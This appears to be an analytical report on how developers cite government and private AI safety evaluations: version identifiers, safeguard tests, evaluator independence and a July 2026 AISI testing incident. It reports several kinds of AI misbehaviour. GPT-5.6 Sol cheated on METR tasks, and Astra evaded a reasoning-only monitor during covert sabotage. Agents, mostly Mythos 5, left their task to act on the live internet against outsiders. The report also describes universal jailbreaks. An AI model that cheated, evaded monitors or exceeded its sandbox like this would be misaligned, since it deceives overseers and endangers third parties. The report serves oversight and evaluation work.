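METR, a private tester, found its main measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol unreliable because the model had cheated so often. The measurement, called a "time horizon", is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. When a model cheats often, the result depends heavily on how METR counts those runs. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do, while counting them as failures may miss tasks it could have solved honestly. A developer therefore could not fairly use the number as evidence of either high or low ability.

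AISI was similarly careful about whether overseers can monitor Astra. It measured several of the skills a model would need to escape notice. Astra solved longer problems without written reasoning, and it followed instructions about the form of its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI concluded that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring. But AISI had not finished testing Astra on long tasks with tools, and it made no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

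In its own experiments, OpenAI asked Astra to secretly sabotage company systems while doing ordinary coding work. Astra was much better than Sol at evading a monitor that saw only the model's reasoning, but it almost never evaded a purpose-built monitor that could also see its actions. How easy Astra is to monitor therefore depends on the monitor as well as the model, and AISI measured only the model.

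AISI's later, broader paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

### Whether the safeguards hold

OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and aims only to make them hard to find. A test of the safeguards therefore measures how much effort it takes to find one.

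One universal jailbreak is enough to disprove a claim that a model's safeguards are robust against people with the testers' skill, time and access. AISI found such jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of testing.

These attacks also weaken part of OpenAI's reasoning about risk. OpenAI argues that serious hacking takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model. If each exchange needed its own jailbreak, the hacking would demand far more of the attacker and the model's work would get worse. But some of AISI's jailbreaks lasted through long tasks, and they appeared not to lower the model's scores on public hacking tests.

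AISI's experts broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. That refutes a claim that breaking them takes weeks, but it doesn't support a claim that it takes at least six hours, because another team might be faster.

Jailbreak times are more useful for comparing models, provided the testers and their access stay the same. The British government's announcement of AISI's December 2025 trends report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, said the time to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold improvement. Every system AISI tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass.

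When testers find nothing, how much that tells us depends on how hard they looked and what they were looking for. The table compares three rounds of outside testing.

| Test | What the testers could see | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI on GPT-5.6 | The safety monitor's reasoning, the exact policy wording and live labels from the filters | Several rounds | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round |
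| Four private organisations on GPT-5.6 | The safety monitor's reasoning and live labels from the filters | More than a month | Findings that OpenAI says it fixed before launch |
| Four private organisations on Astra | Feedback on blocking decisions at different stages | Not stated | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

The last result looks much better than the first, and Astra's safeguards are probably stronger. On a fixed set of hacking requests written to get past earlier models, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0%. But the tests differ in too many ways for the table to show how much stronger Astra's safeguards are. OpenAI describes less access for the Astra testers and does not say how many hours they spent. It also set a demanding standard for a finding. In cybersecurity, a jailbreak had to get past the policies and leave the model able to build working attacks on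 ExploitBench, so weaker jailbreaks would not appear in the result.

OpenAI's own teams did find new jailbreaks for Astra. They could read the model's reasoning and the internal safety policies, and some of their attacks got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI says it has added fixes and continues to test them. The outside result therefore did not rule out jailbreaks that people with more access could find.

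Without an AISI result, the outside evidence for Astra supports only the claim that four experienced teams, with the access they had, did not find a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria.

### From test results to a decision about release

Even very good tests of what a model can do cannot show how much harm it will cause. AISI's range, for example, starts with the attacker already inside the network. To estimate real harm, a developer also has to know how attackers would get in, how many would try, what they could already do without the model, and how quickly defenders would react. A model that saves an expert 20 hours of work may matter a great deal to a criminal group with few experts but very little to a state with hundreds.

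Reports also cover only the risks that somebody chose to test, so if a report leaves out a subject, a reader can't assume the model has no problems there. OpenAI includes AISI results on GPT-5.6's hacking, alignment, monitorability and cyber safeguards, but none on biology. AISI's sabotage tests concern safety research at an AI company and provide little evidence about how the model would behave in a bank.

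The decision to release a model also depends on its benefits and on how much risk is acceptable, so two people could agree on every score in this section and still disagree about the release.

| Claim in the safety case | What a test report can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a dangerous ability | One genuine success proves it under the test conditions | Whether it works against real defenders, and how often |
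| The model lacks a dangerous ability | It failed these tasks with these tools and this budget | Larger budgets, better tools, deliberate failure and later progress |
| The model tends to misbehave | It did so in this situation at roughly this rate | The rate in ordinary use |
| The model behaves well | No common tendency to misbehave appeared in these situations | Rare behaviour, other situations and conduct outside tests |
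| The safeguards can be broken | People with this skill and access broke them in this time | Whether ordinary attackers could, and whether later barriers would stop them |
| The safeguards are robust | These testers found no attack that met the criteria | More time, more skill, more access and new methods |
| The model will not cause serious harm | Part of the argument, about what the model can do | Attackers' numbers and alternatives, and the strength of defences |
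| No other serious risk exists | Nothing beyond the areas tested | Every untested risk |
| The release is acceptable | Some of the facts that the decision needs | The benefits, the tolerable level of risk and who should decide |

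## How is a report tied to the model that is released?

A test result applies to the system that the evaluators tested. Developers usually refer to that system by a product name, such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Fable 5, but one name can cover many systems.

### What a model's name leaves out

The most basic difference is in the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A developer can train a model further and keep its name. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI says that its scores for older models come from their latest versions and may differ from those it published at launch. "GPT-5.4" in a table from April 2026 may therefore not be the GPT-5.4 that outsiders tested before its release. *Version Drift*, a newsletter article, describes a much earlier case in which researchers got substantially different results from the March and June versions of GPT-4. They could not tell whether OpenAI had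 changed the weights, the safety policies or something else.

The same weights can also behave very differently behind different safeguards. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same weights, according to their *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5 is open to the public and has extra filters for hacking and biology, while Mythos 5 lacks them and is open only to vetted partners. Mythos 5 built full working attacks for more than half of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts at the same test.

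The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation, also affects behaviour. With no system prompt, Fable 5 responded safely to 96.9% of harmful requests. In Anthropic's app, which has one, it responded safely to 98.5%, so it failed about half as often.

Tools and reasoning effort matter most for tests of ability. GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with a setting that uses more computing power on each answer. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's, but it tested Pro separately where it thought the setting could change the risk. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) says the scores it gets on a well-known programming test tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores. It thinks the likely causes are differences in system prompts, the software around the model and token budgets.

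Finally, two people using GPT-5.5 at the same time may encounter different safeguards. Security professionals who verify their identity can get help that OpenAI blocks for everyone else, and accounts that look suspicious may face stricter blocking.

How much a mismatch between the tested and released models matters depends on the claim. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared a Chinese model with American models whose safeguards the institutes had switched off, although the public versions have them on. That mismatch is harmless to a claim that a model is unable to do something, because if the model fails with its safeguards off, the public version will almost certainly fail too, given the same tools and budget. But the test provides no evidence about whether the safeguards work.

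### What "representative" and "near-final" mean

Developers rarely publish a version number for the system that outsiders tested. They describe it in a few words instead.

| Phrase | What it refers to | What a reader can infer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| "early checkpoints" | The versions of Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking tests | Anthropic kept developing the model afterwards | How much the model changed |
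| "representative launch checkpoint" | The version of GPT-5.5 that AISI and CAISI received | OpenAI considered it close to the release | Whether it was identical, and how OpenAI judged this |
| "reduced refusals" | A second checkpoint of GPT-5.5 for hacking tests | Refusals hid less of the model's ability | How often it still refused |
| "near-final" | The system prompt in some of Fable 5's safety tests | The prompt was not quite the one at launch | What Anthropic changed |
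| "final launch version" | The cyber safeguards of Fable 5 that AISI attacked | The test matches the safeguards on release day | Any later changes |

"Representative" is the hardest of these terms to interpret. Anthropic also uses it for the earlier version of Mythos 5 that biology experts tested. In a footnote about its earlier version without refusal training, Anthropic says it did not directly compare that version's performance with the final model's, but expected the abilities relevant to risk to be broadly similar. So a developer may call a checkpoint representative because it expects the checkpoint to resemble the final model, without having measured the similarity. OpenAI may have had better grounds for using the word about GPT-5.5, but it doesn't give them.

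When the tested model is an early checkpoint, a reassuring result is weaker evidence about the released model than an alarming one, because further training usually adds ability. The early version of Mythos 5 that AISI tested completed the 32-step company network in six of ten attempts, and the final model can probably do the same. The early version failed to complete the simulated industrial control system, but the final model might succeed, and AISI drew no strong conclusion from the failure.

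The AISI text in Anthropic's card has the names "Claude Mythos 5" and "Claude Fable 5" in square brackets. AISI probably used other names in its original text, perhaps because Anthropic had not announced the models yet. If so, anyone matching the card to AISI's files would need to know the original names.

A developer could support the claim that the tested checkpoint is "representative" of the released model by running the same tests on both and publishing the differences. CAISI did something similar with DeepSeek V4 when it reproduced the developer's score on a science test called GPQA Diamond to rule out errors in its own set-up. The test has 198 questions, so a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 4 points. Comparing scores this way would reveal a badly configured model but could easily miss a small difference between two checkpoints.

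### The GPT-5.5 safeguard test

A badly configured model spoiled AISI's check of GPT-5.5's safeguards. These safeguards had several layers. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5 to refuse harmful requests, a fast filter picked out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second AI model examined those conversations and blocked dangerous answers.

OpenAI reports that AISI's experts built a universal jailbreak in six hours, and that it produced forbidden content for every malicious hacking request OpenAI had provided, including in longer, multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify that the final configuration was effective because the version it received had "a configuration issue". OpenAI published the system card on 23 April 2026 without that verification.

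AISI's finding therefore concerns safeguards that OpenAI had already changed by launch. The jailbreak may or may not have worked on the new ones.

OpenAI also has evidence about the launch safeguards from private testers who attacked GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that the final configuration blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that the testers had found and OpenAI had verified. It does not say whether it tried AISI's jailbreak on that configuration, though it probably did, as this would be an obvious check.

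How much the tests show about the launch safeguards depends on what the configuration issue was. A successful attack would prove little if the tested version was missing a filter, and so would a failed attack if that version was stricter than the public one. OpenAI doesn't describe the problem or give any dates, so outsiders can't tell whether AISI could have received a corrected version before the release.

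OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing a check that failed. But a careful reader would assume that experts could still break the launch safeguards, especially since AISI later broke those of GPT-5.6 in every round.

### When another model gives the answer

Testers of Claude Fable 5 could not always be sure which model had answered them. When the filters flag a request in Anthropic's apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the app tells the user. Through the API, which other software uses to reach the model, a flagged request fails unless the customer has switched on this fallback.

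*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, describes how independent testers found out which model had done the work. They had to search the logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, because it recorded each switch between models in a separate log entry and not in the answer itself. On one test of long tasks, the work sometimes switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 partway through, so the result came from both models.

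The testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5. On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.2% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 retried the questions that Fable 5 had refused. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5 scored 55.6% and ranked 94th. The higher score measures a service that combines both models, and the lower one measures what a customer gets without the fallback. Neither measures how well Fable 5's weights could have answered the refused questions, which an inability argument would need to establish.

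AISI's results in Anthropic's card also concern two systems. AISI tested hacking ability on Mythos 5, without the extra filters, and tested the filters on Fable 5. Suppose Anthropic wants to claim that the public can't get serious hacking help from Fable 5. The Mythos 5 results show what an attacker would gain by getting past the filters, and the Fable 5 results show how hard that is. AISI called the Fable 5 results interim and was still testing when Anthropic released the model. A citation should therefore also give the stage the test had reached.

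Much of the private evidence about Fable 5's safeguards comes from a different model, Opus 4.8. By 5 June, a public contest had received about 100,000 attempts to break similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, while a private contest on Fable 5 had received 2,000. Anthropic acknowledges that the two systems are not identical, because one part of the filter reads the model's internal activity and differs from model to model.

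### What reference numbers and hashes identify

A good citation includes a version reference, which identifies the model, the safeguard configuration and the edition of the report. No common identifier specifies all three alone.

| Identifier | What it identifies | What it does not identify |
|---|---|---|
| Docket reference | An agency's file on a matter | One document in the file, unless the citation adds a document number |
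| Report number | A publication | The tested model, and often the edition |
| DOI | A permanent online record of a publication | The tested model, and sometimes the edition |
| Revision date | The day the publisher last changed a document | What changed |
| Cryptographic hash | The exact contents of a file | Anything outside the file |

Publishers can include a document's edition in its DOI. The DOI of NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) ends in "ipd", for "initial public draft". NIST also asked commenters to put the draft's report number, NIST AI 200-2, in the subject line, so the number also served as a docket reference.

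A cryptographic hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single character in the file produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same hash. If AISI recorded the hash of the weights it tested, an auditor could later check whether the developer had released the same weights. The hash would not cover filters or a system prompt stored elsewhere. It would change if the developer saved the same weights in a different format. The public could not check a closed model's hash because they don't have the file.

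When testers can reach a model only through an API, *The Missing Metadata in Most Language-Model Claims*, a newsletter article, suggests recording the provider's model identifier, the test date and any evidence that the provider kept the version fixed. If testers can't get an exact version, they should say so.

CAISI's published model evaluations have few of these identifiers. Its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro has a title, a release date of 1 May 2026 and an update date of 2 May. The institutes released the joint report on Kimi K3 on 23 July and updated it on 12 August. Neither has a report number, a DOI or an explanation of the update. CAISI cites its own earlier work by title and section.

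NIST, which houses CAISI, numbers its guidance and research. For example, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) was published as NIST AI 800-3, with a DOI. But the model evaluations have no numbers in NIST's list of the center's output. This is strange because a safety case is much more likely to depend on a model evaluation than on a methods paper.

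UK AISI lists its posts by title and usually by topic and date, but without report numbers. The list gives no date for the post on GPT-5.5's hacking ability. A date would help because the model has three different published scores on the same kind of task.

CAISI is better at recording how it ran a test than at identifying the exact model it tested. For DeepSeek V4, it gives each model's reasoning level, the token budgets and the software that ran the longer tasks. It does not give a hash of DeepSeek's weights, which anyone could have checked because the weights are public. The Kimi K3 report appeared four days before the developer's deadline for publishing the weights, so a hash would have let readers confirm that the published model was the one tested. However, the evaluators may have used a hosted copy and had no file to hash.

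### The system card changes too

Developers also revise the documents in which they cite the tests. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026 and revised it on three later dates that month. On 9 September it removed a chart and expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. A citation from the day of release would refer to a version with less discussion of these limits. On 22 September OpenAI corrected health scores that had come from a misconfigured test. It also noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests, and it put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. The card now has two sets of results for some tests, so a citation has to specify which one it uses.

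Anthropic revised the Fable 5 card two days after publishing it, to relabel figures in three sections from "Mythos" to "Fable". The names stand for different safeguards, so the wrong label changes what the figures are evidence for. Anthropic also corrected the reasoning effort listed for one result from "max" to "high".

Anthropic made a more important revision to the card after it changed the safeguard that limits Fable 5's help with building competing AI models. The changed safeguard switched users to an Opus model. The cards of 9 June and 11 June therefore describe different safeguard configurations of a model with the same name.

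Both companies published a list of changes, which makes these problems fairly easy to spot. Anyone who cites a system card in a safety case should give the date of the edition and keep a copy.

### How other industries handle versions and secrets

Buyers of security products have long had a similar problem, because vendors change their software after an evaluation. Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating such products, addresses this by tying each certificate to a named version. A laboratory tests the product in a configuration the vendor has described in detail, and a national body issues the certificate. If the vendor changes the product, it can send the body an impact analysis that lists the changes and their effects on security. The body can extend the certificate to the new version if the changes are minor, but major changes need a new evaluation, which can reuse parts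 of the old one.

Under such a system, OpenAI's updates to GPT-5.5's safeguards would surely have counted as major, because AISI had tested those safeguards. OpenAI would have needed another check before citing the earlier test for the new version.

A well-known drawback of Common Criteria is that a customer who installs an urgent security fix may no longer have the certified version, so the rules can seem to punish good maintenance. The drawback would be worse for AI, because developers often change filters and prompts, and the effects of a change are harder to predict. An engineer can often trace which functions of a program depend on an altered line of code, but nobody can reliably trace which of a model's behaviors more training will affect.

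The US system of drug master files lets a company that makes a drug ingredient give the details of its process to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) without revealing them to the drug makers that buy from it. The FDA gives the file a number. A drug maker cites that number in its application and includes a letter in which the ingredient company authorises the FDA to consult the file. The FDA reads the file when it reviews the application. If the ingredient company changes the file, it must tell the drug makers it has authorised to cite it.

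AISI could use a similar system for its biology tests. It could place the full report in a numbered file and let the developer cite the number. A regulator with the right clearance could read the report, so the developer could rely on a secret result without summarising it. But the system works for drugs because the FDA has to approve the product and can demand to see the evidence, and no British or American agency has that role for AI models. The public could learn from the file number only that a file exists. The FDA doesn't approve master files on their own, so drug makers can't present a file number as an endorsement, and AI developers shouldn't be able to either.

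### A citation record for GPT-5.5

Developers could adopt the useful parts of both systems without waiting for a regulator by attaching a short record to each outside test they cite. The table shows an example for AISI's test of GPT-5.5's safeguards, filled in from OpenAI's card.

| Field | What OpenAI discloses | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Report and edition | GPT-5.5 system card, section on AISI's cyber safeguard testing, edition of 24 April 2026 | A reference to AISI's own report |
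| Model identifier | "GPT-5.5" | The exact checkpoint in the safeguard test |
| Safeguard configuration | The one before OpenAI's "several updates" | Version numbers for that one, the faulty one and the launch one |
| Access | A set of malicious requests from OpenAI, including long tasks | What AISI could see of the filters, and whether it used ChatGPT or the API |
| Test dates | Six hours of expert work on the jailbreak | When AISI began and finished |
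| Exact claim supported | Experts could break the earlier safeguards in six hours | Any finding by AISI about the launch safeguards |
| Evaluator's approval of the summary | Nothing | Whether AISI approved the wording |
| Events that end its validity | Nothing | Which changes call for a new test |

OpenAI claims that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. The record shows that AISI's test doesn't support this claim. In a safety case, the test belongs with the evidence against it.

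OpenAI knows almost everything that is missing from the table, so it could fill most of the gaps in a few minutes. A bare label such as "cyber safeguards, version 14" would let AISI, OpenAI and a regulator confirm that they were discussing the same safeguards, and it would reveal nothing about how the safeguards work. OpenAI might object that details of its safeguards would help attackers, which is a fair concern about the access field.

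### When does an update need a new test?

The last field is the hardest to fill in. Anthropic updates its system prompts and filters on a different schedule from its models. If every change invalidated a test, hardly any outside evidence would stay valid for long, but if no change did, a developer could keep citing a test of a system that no longer existed.

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a developer link the claims in its safety case to measurements it continues to take after release, and set a limit for each measurement. If a measurement crosses its limit, software flags the claims that depend on it and the developer has to review them. The paper demonstrates the idea on a template for arguments about hacking ability.

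For a safeguard claim, the developer could measure the share of harmful requests that get through and repeat the same requests after every update. To have an 80% chance of noticing that the failure rate has doubled from 1% to 2%, the developer needs about 2,300 requests for each version, which is feasible for an automated test but not for a team of experts working by hand.

The results are comparable only if the test stays the same. *Best Practice* (2026), from the government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to use the same scoring criteria for every model or version they compare. Evaluators who refine a test during testing should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results.

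Repeating old attacks is not enough to show that new safeguards work. Trajectory Labs, a private tester, had developed an attack on an earlier version of Fable 5's safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. If Anthropic had only replayed the original attack, it might have concluded that it had solved the problem. Testers should therefore get time to adapt their attacks after a substantial change to the safeguards. AISI would have needed such time for GPT-5.5.

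A stricter filter doesn't affect an inability claim, but further training, better tools or a larger token budget could undermine it. A new product can also undermine it, even if the weights don't change. In late September, OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A test that gave the model a fixed token budget may be weak evidence of what such an agent could do over several weeks.

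Evidence can also go out of date when the developer changes nothing. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. That made a safeguard test from January weaker evidence, even for an unchanged model. An expiry date in the record would deal with this better than a list of product changes.

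Somebody also has to decide which updates are minor. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic bypassed the institute for the first time with that release. Developers choose their own version numbers, so a name that suggests a minor revision doesn't show outsiders how much training separates Mythos 5.1 from Mythos 5. Under Common Criteria, the body that issued the certificate would decide whether the change was minor. AISI has no such power, so Anthropic could make that decision itself.

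## How independent and how reliable are government evaluators?

A government evaluator is independent if nobody with a stake in a result can influence it, and reliable if its results are usually right. A regulator reading a safety case that cites AISI has to check for both, because an independent team can still run a flawed test and a skilled team can still withhold a result that would embarrass a minister.

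Independence depends on who pays the evaluator, where its staff come from and go next, who chooses the tests, who controls the report, and whether the government wants a particular answer.

### Money and staff

AISI and CAISI are publicly funded, so no developer can cut their budgets after a bad result. Developers do contribute to some of AISI's other work. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the first partners in the Alignment Project, a research fund that AISI set up in 2025. According to AISI, new partners had helped bring the fund to £27 million by February 2026. This tie to developers is fairly weak, because the grants go to outside researchers rather than to the teams that test models.

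Staffing is a bigger concern, because few people can test these models well and many of them have worked for the companies that build them. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at OpenAI. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical people into government even though it pays less than the private sector. The lower pay suggests that these people care about the work, but it also means that a developer can offer almost any of them a raise. Testers who hope to work for a developer later have a mild incentive to be lenient with it now.

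CAISI had no permanent leader in November 2026, according to ABC News. Officials can quietly replace a temporary head, so that person is in a weak position to resist them.

### Who chooses the tests?

AISI designs most of its tests itself, which limits developers' influence over them, but access is voluntary, so a developer can still prevent testing by withholding its model. Anthropic declined twice within a month to submit a model, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). The second refusal came as the White House was asking developers to hold new models back, so it is weak evidence of Anthropic's own attitude to AISI.

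Developers give AISI access to their models voluntarily and may withdraw it, so AISI has a reason to stay on good terms with them. The pressure is probably weaker than it is for a contractor, which may lose its fee if it upsets a developer, because AISI's staff get paid either way. AISI also seems willing to report problems. For example, it reported jailbreaks in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6. However, outsiders can't see what AISI decided not to pursue.

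Governments influence the choice of tests too. When the British government gave AISI its current name in February 2025, it said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That decision determines which subjects AISI's reports leave out, though it doesn't skew the results of AISI's hacking tests.

### Who controls the report?

Outsiders cannot be certain whether developers may edit or block AISI's and CAISI's reports, because the terms of the testing agreements are mostly confidential. AISI does give developers its results before release. More generally, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that when outside assessments use non-public information, developers set the terms in individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees, and can greatly influence the assessments' timing, scope and publication.

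Some published work shows that AISI can disagree with a developer in public. On 23 October 2026, AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations of how Claude Mythos 5 had behaved in an AISI test. The investigations linked to each other, so AISI and Anthropic must have coordinated. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. A developer with full control over AISI's conclusions would presumably not have allowed this disagreement.

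AISI has also published results without naming the models. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* describes tests of 22 anonymised models, with 1.8 million attempts to break safeguards or get the models to do something illicit. Every model was vulnerable. Anonymity makes it easier to publish unfavourable results without losing access to models, but nobody can use these results for or against a particular model's safety case.

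Developers who review a draft can catch factual errors and details that would help attackers, so a right to review is not a problem in itself. It would be a serious problem if they could also remove unwelcome conclusions, and AISI could reassure readers by publishing the clause that covers this.

In the US, the government seems to be the main obstacle. In June 2026, the Trump administration told the center to stop publishing reports on the abilities of leading models, according to Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026). In July the center still co-authored a report with AISI on the Chinese model Kimi K3, which found that it trailed the leading American models at hacking. If officials publish tests of foreign models and withhold tests of American ones, readers will get a skewed picture even if every published score is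 correct.

### Are governments better placed than paid contractors?

A private tester that depends on developers' fees has a reason to please them, a conflict of interest that government evaluators don't have. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the banks' own products, and the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed.

Government evaluators may also know more about the threats. UK AISI argued in 2024 that state-backed evaluators are uniquely able to use information relevant to national security in their tests. For instance, intelligence officers may know which step has stopped terrorist groups from making a certain weapon, and testers can then check whether a model helps with that step. Some contractors also have security clearances, but the government decides what to show them.

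The argument against government evaluators is that they are not neutral. AISI is part of DSIT, the department also responsible for growing the British AI industry. The government announced AISI's current name together with an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like AISI to help British AI testing and certification companies win business in a market that the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They acknowledge that this would require a political decision to widen AISI's remit. This role would also give AISI a commercial interest in the industry, though on behalf of British testers rather than American developers.

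Political aims are more explicit in the US. When the Commerce Department gave CAISI its present form in June 2025, it asked the center to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That September, CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as proof that American AI dominates. The scores may well have been right, but the staff almost certainly knew which result their superiors preferred. More recently, officials asked the staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

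Military and intelligence agencies have their own interest in the models because they may want to use them. If a test shows that a model is very good at hacking, a regulator would see a warning, but an intelligence agency may also see a reason to buy the model and keep the details secret.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Britain can be an honest broker because it is not one of the two AI superpowers. This is plausible for comparisons between American and Chinese models. But AISI's access to American models depends on Washington's tolerance. AISI regained that access in October only after the Trump administration reversed course, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

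Both governments and paid contractors will usually be tempted to be lenient towards a domestic developer. An unfavourable finding from either is therefore especially credible, because it goes against the evaluator's interest, and a reassuring one deserves less weight. But their reasons for leniency differ, so a regulator can trust a claim supported by both a government and a contractor somewhat more than one supported by two contractors who depend on the same developer.

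### The NSA's double role

President Trump's order of June 2026 set up classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects government networks, sets the standard for these tests and decides which models meet it. Developers are then asked to share those models, called "covered frontier models", with the government before release.

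The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to this arrangement because no outside party with the necessary expertise could catch an error. If the NSA set the threshold too high, or chose tasks that don't reflect real attacks, the same office would apply the faulty standard and have little reason to notice the problem.

The proposed remedy is for the Department of Defense to appoint separate assessors from among the federally funded research and development centers. These non-profit organisations, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, do research for the government under long-term contracts that restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, a programme in which outside assessors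 test cloud services before the government authorises them.

Government agencies often write a standard and then apply it, as the FDA does for medicines. But the FDA publishes its rules, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. The NSA's standard is classified, and the White House has declined to release key documents about the testing framework despite an earlier agreement to do so, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

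A wrong decision may do little damage because the scheme is voluntary, but it could do more if developers start to cite the decisions. A statement that the NSA did not designate a model sounds reassuring, but readers can't tell what it means without knowing the threshold.

Extra assessors would also take time and money. The Federation of American Scientists considers this manageable because the centers already have defence contracts, secure buildings and qualified staff.

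The weakest part of the proposal is the assessors' independence from the NSA. The NSA sponsors one of the four organisations the proposal names, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, so that center would be checking the work of the agency that pays for it. The Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, sponsors the other three. These organisations are independent of the developers, but that does not answer the objection, which was about independence from the NSA.

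The government could choose assessors with no NSA funding and have them report to someone outside the defence department. These assessors could check the standard by running the tests on positive controls (models already known to have the ability). This would reveal many errors without making the threshold public.

### When AISI's own test went wrong

Reliability is easier to judge from an evaluator's mistakes than from its reputation. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) details the July incident in which models in a hacking test acted against outsiders.

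AISI ran seven models 122 times in total to compare an existing simulated network with a new one. It had switched off the developers' filters. In ten runs, agents went outside the task and acted on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the number of Mythos 5 runs involved at nine.

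| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

AISI said that several of the cases had been narrow escapes that depended on alert people and not on any technical barrier.

The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it on the morning of 28 July, when general monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour. Nobody had been watching the test itself closely enough to notice earlier. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that detection after the fact would not be enough, according to Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026).

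AISI said that it had accepted the risk of giving earlier models open internet access and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. This may have pushed agents to break the rules, but it does not fully explain why they did, because some agents with correct instructions broke them too.

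The incident doesn't show that AISI's findings are generally wrong. A jailbreak that AISI has demonstrated still works, however badly AISI secured a different test. But several details of the incident matter to anyone who cites AISI's hacking scores.

The faulty instructions are the most direct problem. If they make a task appear to have no permitted solution, an agent may fail for that reason, and its score will understate its ability. A developer that cites such a failure in an inability argument would be relying on AISI's mistake. AISI is adding checks that each task is correctly specified and can be solved as intended.

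The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and other material online that later agents found and used. If all 43 runs had been independent, seeing such behaviour in nine of them would put Mythos 5's true rate under these conditions between about 11% and 35%. Because the runs influenced each other, the real uncertainty is larger. Help from an earlier agent could also inflate a later one's score.

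If AISI took three days to notice this behaviour, it may have missed similar behaviour in other tests. It said it was auditing past evaluations to find out. A developer that cites an AISI hacking test from before August should ask whether the audit has covered that test.

An earlier incident had suggested that AISI's test environment leaked information. In April, the institute reported that an agent in a supposedly sealed environment had worked out that AISI was running it, guessed who its human operator was, and reconstructed part of AISI's recent research activity. An agent that can learn this much may also recognise that it is being tested.

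By 1 October, AISI had tightened internet access. It had also introduced monitoring during the tests and reviewed how it designs them, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. Later that month, Järviniemi and colleagues warned that the invalid reasons models give for their actions could make the models harder to monitor.

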